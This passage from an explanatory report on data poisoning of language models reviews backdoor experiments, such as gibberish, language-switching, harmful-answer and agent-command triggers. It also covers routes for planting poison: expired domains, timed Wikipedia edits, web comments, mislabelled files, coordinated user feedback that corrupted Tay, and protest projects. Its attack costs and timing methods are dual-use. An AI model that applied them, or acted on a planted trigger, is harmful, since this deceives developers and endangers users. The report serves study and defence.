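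The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first tuning the model to follow instructions.

To measure it, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token it produced, then

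perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

An output has a perplexity of 20 if each of its tokens had a 1 in 20 chance, and 400 if each had a 1 in 400 chance. Gibberish has high perplexity because the model spreads its probability over a huge number of tokens, so each one it produces was unlikely. Souly and colleagues counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model size. With 250, it worked on all of them. The arithmetic for the largest model is

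250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. The last column below gives approximate values from charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% attack | Token share of 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
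|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

Measured by final perplexity, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor despite having the highest poison rate, the opposite of what we would expect if clean data diluted the poison. But final perplexity is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength, because once a model is writing gibberish, more poison doesn't make the output much worse. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes ended with perplexities between about 355 and 460, no higher than most did with 250.

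The timing is more informative. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 2-billion-parameter models took 100 to 200, and the 600-million-parameter models 150 to 250. For each of the two smaller sizes, the number was about the same whether the model trained on half the normal amount of data, the normal amount or double. This is the cleanest evidence from pretraining because only the amount of data changed, but it covers just a fourfold range. The comparison across model sizes covers a more than twentyfold range, but size and data change together.

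### Other mixtures of clean and poisoned text

To test more data mixtures with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. This backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

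They also started from three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each on batches made entirely of poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had been trained on. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of delivering the poison, and other attacks can need very different numbers.

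The more poisoned examples each batch contained, the more the attack needed in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends partly on the number of separate updates that include poison. Spread one per batch, 500 poisoned examples produce 500 such updates, but at 50 per batch they produce only ten. Examples in the same batch all act on the same weights, so much of their effect is probably redundant. This hardly affects someone who plants pages on the web, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge dataset will rarely share a batch.

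When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor's attack success rate fell slowly, in one experiment roughly logarithmically. The pattern of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

This decay is hard to reconcile with a count that stays the same across model sizes. If 250 documents are spread evenly, one appears every 48 million tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's training data, and every billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's. The count can stay the same only if the effect of each document decays little before the next one. That seems to be true for gaps of a billion tokens, but might not be for much longer ones.

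### Tuning sets

The pattern was similar in tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer harmful questions. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the result. They fitted a formula to these runs:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate constant as n grows, 0.86^m × ln n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, and three or four more poisoned examples make up for it. The clean data does dilute the poison, but hardly at all. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor guide to datasets outside the range they tested.

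They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's tuning service and again found that the amount of clean data made little difference, although the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. When they taught the model to switch to German instead, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

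The step size affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the dataset size did. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising OpenAI's step-size setting from 1 to 16 cut that number from 90 to 20. Order also mattered in the attack on Llama, which worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. When they all came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards nearly erased the backdoor. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and the attack needed fewer if the model had trained on less clean data first. The amount of clean data can therefore matter when the poisoned examples are bunched together.

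*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a separate study of backdoors in tuned models, similarly finds that in earlier work tens of poisoned examples were often enough for an attack.

### Why a count for backdoors and a share for average quality

The formula for a repeated false claim also applies to triggers. The relevant number is the poison's share of the documents that contain the trigger. If clean text never contains the trigger, that share is 100%, however large the rest of the dataset is.

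Damage to average quality, by contrast, depends on the poison's share of the data, because clean and poisoned examples change the same weights. Halder and colleagues measured a power law of this kind. If its exponent were 1.5, twenty times as much clean text would reduce the damage from the same poisoned documents by a factor of about 90.

By the same reasoning, if the trigger is a phrase that people use naturally, the number of poisoned examples needed should grow in proportion to the dataset. If one clean document in a million contains the phrase, a dataset of 100 million clean documents has 100 that contain it, and a dataset of 10 billion has 10,000. Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never appear in ordinary text, so their results don't test this.

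Peinemann and colleagues make the argument exact for a linear classifier. They prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor if it is extreme enough. With high probability, it works if its size r satisfies

r > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of training examples, R is a limit on the size of the clean ones, and C sets how heavily training penalises errors relative to large weights. τ bounds how much the poisoned example's direction overlaps with any clean example's. If there is no overlap, τ is 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n, so adding clean data does not dilute the poison. If there is some overlap, clean data can dilute the poison, and the size that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to n.

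Peinemann and colleagues extended the result to simple neural networks. However, nobody can make a web page arbitrarily "large" in this sense, and the researchers did not study whether a filter would notice such an extreme example.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned and clean data varies a little in every direction, including the trigger's. The required strength scales as π^(−1/2) if the model can't learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. If the amount of clean data grew twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed, the trigger would have to be about 4.5 times as strong without feature learning and 2.1 times as strong with it.

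So learning features reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it. This is consistent with attacks needing a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, but doesn't prove that they do. The exact results are for a model with a single artificial neuron, although weaker triggers also worked on networks trained on small image datasets when those networks could learn features. A fixed string used as a trigger in text has no obvious "strength" to increase.

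### Which explanations researchers have tested

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data they train on. But in the runs with half and double the data, dilution had little effect even though model size stayed the same, so the offset isn't needed to explain those results. They did not vary model size alone. The closest comparison is between the 600-million-parameter models trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion. The larger models picked up the backdoor after somewhat fewer poisoned documents, but the ranges overlap.

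Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Each of their two triggers was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. They counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With the more effective trigger, the attack worked on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. This is good evidence that the same amount of poison can have a greater effect on larger models.

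The idea that a backdoor requires a fixed number of updates on poisoned data has less support. It fits the batch-density results, but Souly and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. The GPT-3.5 Turbo runs show that the number of updates can't be the only factor. Those runs used one example per batch, so 20 poisoned examples meant 20 updates and 90 meant 90, and the backdoor took fewer updates when each update was larger.

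### Does scale make poisoning easier?

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, the 2025 International AI Safety Report also took their result as undermining the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays flat as models and datasets grow.
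2. A larger dataset gives the attacker more places to insert them.
3. Enough of the documents survive the developer's filters.
4. The result for gibberish carries over to harmful behaviour.

A flat count alone would show only that poisoning gets no harder with scale. It gets easier only if attackers also find more openings.

In a short summary, Souly and colleagues say that the 250 documents work "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic more cautiously says it is unclear how far the trend will hold in larger models. The largest dataset in the study had 260 billion tokens, while Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model was also much smaller than the leading mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If larger models compensate for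 dilution by learning faster, a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter would see the poisoned documents diluted but would not learn faster to make up for it.

Souly and colleagues assume that the attack surface grows in proportion to the dataset, but they didn't measure it. Whether it does depends on where the extra text comes from. Crawling more forums gives an attacker more places to post, while licensing more books does not. Anthropic also argues that getting any particular page into the training data was always harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, because someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. If that is right, needing only a fixed number of documents removes a fairly small obstacle. The argument also raises the question of whether to count documents or tokens, which can't be settled from this study because it didn't compare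 poisoned documents of different lengths.

The experiment did not include filtering, since the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. Pages of random tokens should be among the easier kinds of poison to catch. A filter that removed 99% of them would raise the attacker's requirement from 250 documents to 25,000. If each attempt had only the 0.13% chance of success that Graf and colleagues estimate for a planted comment, the attacker would need about 192,000 attempts. These multipliers don't depend on the size of the dataset, so filtering makes the attack harder but doesn't restore the old rule that larger datasets are safer, unless the developers of larger models also filter better.

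The biggest doubt is whether the result carries over to harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues could not easily test harmful answers during pretraining, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway. Their tuning runs did involve harmful answers, but an attacker needs access to the tuning data to poison it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the experiment doesn't show 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

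More complicated backdoors can also need many more examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present. With nine strings, some training runs did not reach the target accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did not.

Hu and colleagues come closest to repeating the original design with a harmful action. In some runs they trained each model on about 25 tokens of text per parameter and planted a fixed number of poisoned documents. The table shows how often their rare-string trigger worked after all later training. As before, the trigger counts as working if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

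| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Attacks using 250 documents with the other trigger, a type of file path, had a 0.0% success rate at all three model sizes. The attack therefore failed in every test with the well-known figure of 250 documents. On the largest model, it still worked occasionally when poison made up 0.0005% of tokens, but that took 2,500 documents.

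The figures in the row for 50,000 documents rise and fall without a steady trend. Each comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied a lot. With a higher dose of poison, three 1.7-billion-parameter models scored between 0.3% and 9.4%. The documents were also short, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held only an eighth as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250. Where the attack failed, it is unclear whether the models never learned the backdoor or lost it in later training, because the researchers could test the agents properly only after teaching them the chat format.

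Later training can also remove more of the poison's effect from larger models. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. In Hu and colleagues' main runs, by contrast, the larger agents were more likely to act on the trigger after tuning. The models, data and planted behaviour all differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they show that a larger model isn't always easier to poison, even when it learns the poison from the same number of documents.

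## Where poisoned data enters the data lifecycle

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to find a way to get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that hundreds of earlier papers assumed the attacker could do this.

The data lifecycle is the path data takes from its source through collection, storage, processing, training, tuning and evaluation. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, an attacker can either tamper with something the developer obtains from outside or break into the developer's systems and alter the data there. The table below lists the main entry points.

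| Entry point | Who can change the data | Access they need | Trace they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | Anyone who can publish a page, post a comment or buy a domain | An ordinary user's | Archived copies of the page, domain ownership records |
| Shared or purchased datasets | The publisher or seller, or anyone who uploads an altered copy | An account on a hosting site, or a sales contract | Differences from the original, if someone kept it |
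| Storage | Employees, or intruders with stolen credentials | Permission to write files | Access logs and changed files, if the company monitors them |
| Labelling | Contractors, or outsiders who can fool an automatic labeller | A labelling account, or the ability to submit items | Labels linked to a worker, disagreement with other labellers |
| Preference votes and user feedback | Any user whose feedback the developer trains on | A user account | Votes linked to accounts and times |
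| Model-written data | Whoever controls the writing model, its instructions or its source text | Varies from a public web page to the developer's own systems | Records of prompts and sources, if the developer keeps them |
| Evaluation sets | The maintainer, or anyone with permission to edit the files | Permission to write files | Version history |

### Buying expired domains

The publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and distributing them may breach copyright. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, and the pictures may have changed since the list was made. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap.

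An attacker can take over a website without hacking it, because anyone can buy a domain name once its owner stops paying for it. The attacker can then put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who later downloads the dataset will get it. The attacker can't change the caption, which is part of the published list, but can choose to buy domains whose pictures have useful captions.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 for domains that had expired and were for sale. By buying these domains at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for under $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets had more expired domains, but newer ones had some too. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M's images on the day it was released, because domains had expired during the nearly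 one year its makers spent collecting image addresses.

The attack is worthwhile only if people still download the datasets. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to them, returning an error message instead of a picture. Even with a strict test to separate dataset downloads from other traffic, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

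They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the same number of images made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had already done this. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They searched LAION-400M less thoroughly, checking a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one altered picture.

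### Editing a page just before a snapshot

An attacker who can change a page for only a few minutes can still poison a dataset if the page is copied during that time. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and gives them complete copies, or snapshots, instead. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

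English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process lasted nearly a day and went through the articles in the same order and at about the same speed each time. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach an article:

predicted time = start of new snapshot + (article's time in last snapshot − start of last snapshot)

Most of these predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. The attacker has to make the edit early enough for the snapshot to include it, but late enough that nobody reverses it first. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. Using pessimistic assumptions about the timing, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy,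 so their timing is easier to predict.

The researchers made no edits, so nobody has tested these estimates directly. They expected Wikipedia's bans and its limits on rapid editing to stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. An attacker targeting only a few articles would have less trouble with those limits and could try again at the next snapshot.

### What the maintainers changed

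After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six of the datasets began including cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. When a user turns on the check, the tool discards any image that an attacker has replaced.

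The hash check also discards pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who applied the check would have lost 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to exclude a few poisoned ones. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

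The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia articles in a random order, or holding back each snapshot until editors had time to correct it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that they changed the process.

### Getting a comment into the training data

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind OLMo 3. About 97% of the documents available for the dataset come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted roughly 40,000 English-language items from the Pravda propaganda network in this archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. But developers filter the archive heavily before training, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

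Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text would survive that filtering. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. To avoid harming real sites, they took archived pages, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3.

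| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has public comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through about 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The chance of success for a page picked at random is therefore

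0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, planting the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor would take about 190,000 attempts.

However, an "attempt" here includes pages without comments, which make up 96.6% of the total and which an attacker would skip. For a comment that appears on a page, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so roughly 6,300 published comments would be enough. Many sites slow the attacker down by requiring an account, but in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without one.

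Getting 6,300 comments published may be harder than it sounds. The comments that the researchers replaced had already got past any spam filter or moderator, so the test doesn't measure how many new comments would get through. The pages containing them were also already in the archive, whereas an attacker would have to guess which pages the next crawl would visit. For both reasons, the estimates are too favourable to the attacker. With another developer's filters, the result could be higher or lower.

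Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier ones had passed the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment's survival depends more on the quality of the page than on how well the comment is written.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That 0.13% is the text an attacker could reach in principle, but reaching all of it would mean commenting on every page that allows comments.

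### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements on websites don't end up in the text that developers collect. Buying them therefore would not poison that text, even though it looks easier than posting comments because an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once.

Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before a browser has run the page's scripts. At that point, the page has only an empty box for the advertisement and a script that will request one when a reader opens the page. In a study of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% of the slots were empty boxes, and none held a text advertisement.

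Some crawlers do run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs them. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame. The browser keeps a frame's contents apart from the rest of the page, so the text extraction software can't reach the words inside. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, all of it either Google's suggested search topics or stray code. Sponsored articles are a possible exception, because their text is part of the page. The researchers left them out because a site's owner normally approves each one, which makes them hard to place in large numbers.

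### What the planted comments did to models

To test whether comments that got through would matter, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included praise for one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They gave each model pairs of new sentences that differed only in which brand came out ahead, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The tuning data were ordinary, unpoisoned chat and safety examples.

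| Poison as a share of tokens | 65 million, before tuning | 65 million, after tuning | 1.3 billion, before tuning | 1.3 billion, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the smallest dose raised the larger model's preference by 11.2 points and the smaller model's by 3.0. After tuning, the larger model's preference was only 2.3 to 3.3 points above the clean model's. The test had just 20 comparisons for each pair of brands, so differences this small could be due to chance.

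The poison in these runs was formatted as a chat with user and assistant labels, so a developer could easily filter it out. Poison written as plain text without labels worked about as well before tuning, but after tuning it had no measurable effect on the largest model.

Even the smallest dose was far more than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. If each comment has a 4% chance of reaching the final dataset, the attacker would have to publish around 260,000 comments to produce a brand preference that mostly disappears once the developer turns the model into a chatbot. A backdoor with a rare trigger might need far fewer, but the experiment didn't include one.

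### Shared datasets and storage

Developers also use datasets compiled by other people. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes an attacker who releases a new dataset or an altered copy of an existing one. People may trust the copy because they trust the original. A developer can compare the two if the original is still available, but has nothing to compare a new dataset with. A purchased dataset can be just as hard to check if the seller won't disclose its sources.

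An attacker may also get into a company's own storage. An outsider came close to doing so in 2020, according to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had misconfigured a server so that anyone could register for its private code repository. A security researcher who registered found keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples.

MITRE ATLAS warns that someone with access to training data could make a system like Clearview's misidentify people. It doesn't record that anyone altered Clearview's data, or whether the keys allowed changes. Good logs would show an intruder's changes, but they may not expose an employee whose job is to edit the data, because a malicious edit looks like that person's normal work.

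### Labels and the VirusTotal case

A labelling contractor can poison data without breaking into any system, because the contractor already chooses the labels. A developer can give some items to several workers and check who often disagrees with the others. This may expose one dishonest worker, but it won't help if all the workers follow the same bad instructions.

If a program assigns the labels, an outsider may be able to make it assign wrong ones. Many malware detectors learn from files on VirusTotal, a site where anyone can submit a suspicious file and see how various antivirus products classify it. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious patterns to harmless programs so that antivirus products labelled the programs as malware. A detector trained on those labels would learn to block harmless software.

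MITRE ATLAS lists a real incident on the same site and dates it to 2020. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of one sample and submitted them within a short time. The variants all had the same compile time and most didn't run, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as ransomware.

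MITRE ATLAS and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, class this as data poisoning. The evidence for the submissions and misleading labels is good, but MITRE ATLAS lists the culprit as unknown and gives no measurements of any detector becoming less accurate. The definition of poisoning requires that the person wanted to affect a model, which isn't certain without a known motive. They may have been testing which variants antivirus products could recognise.

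### User feedback and Tay

If a developer trains on users' votes, anyone with an account can supply preference data. A burst of identical votes from new accounts would be easy to spot, but the same votes might go unnoticed if they were spread over several months. The attacker's main difficulty is casting enough votes. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons to plant their backdoor. At that rate, an attacker would need 50,000 votes out of a million.

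The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. According to MITRE ATLAS, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users of the message board 4chan coordinated to fill them with racist and abusive language. They used a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay post whatever they dictated. Tay was soon abusing other users, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

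MITRE ATLAS reports that Tay produced abuse without being prompted for it, which suggests poisoning. The posts that users dictated are not evidence of poisoning, since a program that never learned anything would have repeated them too. MITRE ATLAS does not report how often the unprompted abuse happened, so it is unclear how much of Tay's behaviour came from training.

### Model-written data and evaluation sets

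Developers often have one model write or rewrite training data for another. An attacker can then poison that data by tampering with the writing model, its instructions or the text it rewrites. The earlier experiments with slanted answers and number sequences show that a model's bias can pass into data it writes. Rewriting also makes poison harder to trace, because the new version of a false claim may share no wording with the page it came from.

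Rewriting web pages with a language model destroys some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in web pages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents. In poison meant to make a model answer harmful questions, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

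If a developer rewrote all its web text this way, planting 250 gibberish documents through comments would take about 16 million attempts instead of 190,000. Planting 250 brand claims would take just under 300,000 attempts. Rewriting therefore hinders someone planting a backdoor with an odd trigger much more than it hinders a propagandist.

Tampering with an evaluation set can change which model people use, though it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense because the model doesn't learn from that set. If a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the highest score, an altered answer key could lead the developer to release a worse version. Someone with access could also remove the questions most likely to reveal a poisoned model. The developer can detect both kinds of change by comparing the files with an earlier copy.

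Deliberately adding test questions and their answers to the training data is data poisoning. An attacker could do this for a public test by posting the answers on the web. A model trained on this data can score well from memory without being good at the task.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly to protest against AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists using Nightshade, software that makes pictures hard for AI systems to learn from while leaving them looking almost the same to people. The article gives no example of a commercial model that Nightshade has damaged. It argues that AI companies' filtering makes their models hard to poison, and that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be easier targets because they rely on narrower data with fewer checks. If so, protesters could harm people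 who have nothing to do with the companies they oppose.

Website owners can also feed bad data to crawlers. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes Nepenthes, a program for trapping crawlers that ignore a site's robots.txt file, which lists what they may not visit. Nepenthes leads the crawler through an endless maze of pages and can fill them with computer-generated gibberish. The maze wastes a crawler's time even if developers later filter out the gibberish.

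Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. Futurism, citing The Register, says the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the aim is to damage it. An insider told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) also describes the founders as people involved in developing AI, but neither outlet names them.

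The campaign and its aims are real, but its effect is unknown. Futurism says it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily remove the bad code. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by research in which small amounts of malicious data were enough to poison a model. The best-known such results involve backdoors with rare triggers. Buggy code has no trigger, so its effect should depend on its share of the training data, and a few hundred pages would probably do very little.

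### Has anyone poisoned a leading model?

Recent claims of successful poisoning mostly involve search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit poisoning group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This doesn't show that any model was trained on the claim.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among tech journalists. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They almost certainly found the page through live search, because a day is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result. Schneier, however, presents the case as an example of poisoned training data.

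None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of someone changing a leading deployed language model through its training data. Tay was a real product, but it came out years before today's large models. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Companies keep most of their training data secret and have little reason to announce tampering, and a precise backdoor would pass their ordinary tests. To confirm a case, an investigator would need the training set and a matched model trained without the planted documents. Only the developer is likely to have the necessary data and computing power.

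## Why poisoning outlasts later training

Whether a planted effect survives later training is a separate question from whether attackers can poison the data for any given stage, though people often confuse the two. Attackers need access to the data, which depends largely on the entry points in the data lifecycle. Whether the effect then survives depends on what the later training contains, and in experiments some effects have survived and others have not.

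### What clean training does to a backdoor

Deleting a poisoned document from the training set does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The document affected the model by causing updates to its weights, and training has mixed those updates with many others to the same weights. No part of the weights file corresponds to the document, so the developer has nothing to delete there.

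But the effect isn't always spread evenly through the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which researchers suppressed a backdoor by disabling roughly 3% of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. In another study it cites, triggers that made a model switch languages largely used the heads that already controlled the output language, so disabling those heads could also damage the model's ordinary use of languages.

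Later training can undo a backdoor only if it pushes the weights the other way. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse a single step of clean training. To a first approximation,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − step size × (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response to the trigger. Its gradient is g_b, and the gradient of the loss on clean examples is g_c. Clean training weakens the backdoor when g_b and g_c point in roughly opposite directions, which makes their dot product negative, but does not change it when they are at right angles.

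If the trigger is rare, training on clean examples seldom counteracts the backdoor directly. It disturbs the backdoor mainly by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other tasks.

A stronger backdoor can withstand more of this damage. Suppose the other words in a spam message give it a score of −4 in the simple spam filter. If "blue heron" has a weight of 5, the filter gives the message a 73% chance of being legitimate, and a weight of 9 raises that to 99%, so both backdoors let the message through. If side effects of later training then lower each weight by 3, the chances fall to 12% and 88%, and only the stronger backdoor still works. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed mainly in backdoor strength or mainly in how well the gradients agreed. Greater strength and closer agreement were each associated with better survival.

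Bouger and colleagues ran the most direct test of the mechanism. They planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three unrelated words, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models on ordinary web text for 20 more steps of 1,024 passages each. This training did not affect the backdoors when the text contained no triggers. When 1% of the passages, about 205 in total, contained one of the triggers followed by the passage's normal continuation, that trigger stopped working.

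Twenty steps is a short run, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted did fade slowly over thousands of clean steps. But the comparison isolates the most important factor, whether the later data contains the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately include it, and a rare string won't turn up by chance.

### Sleeper agents and the first pretraining tests

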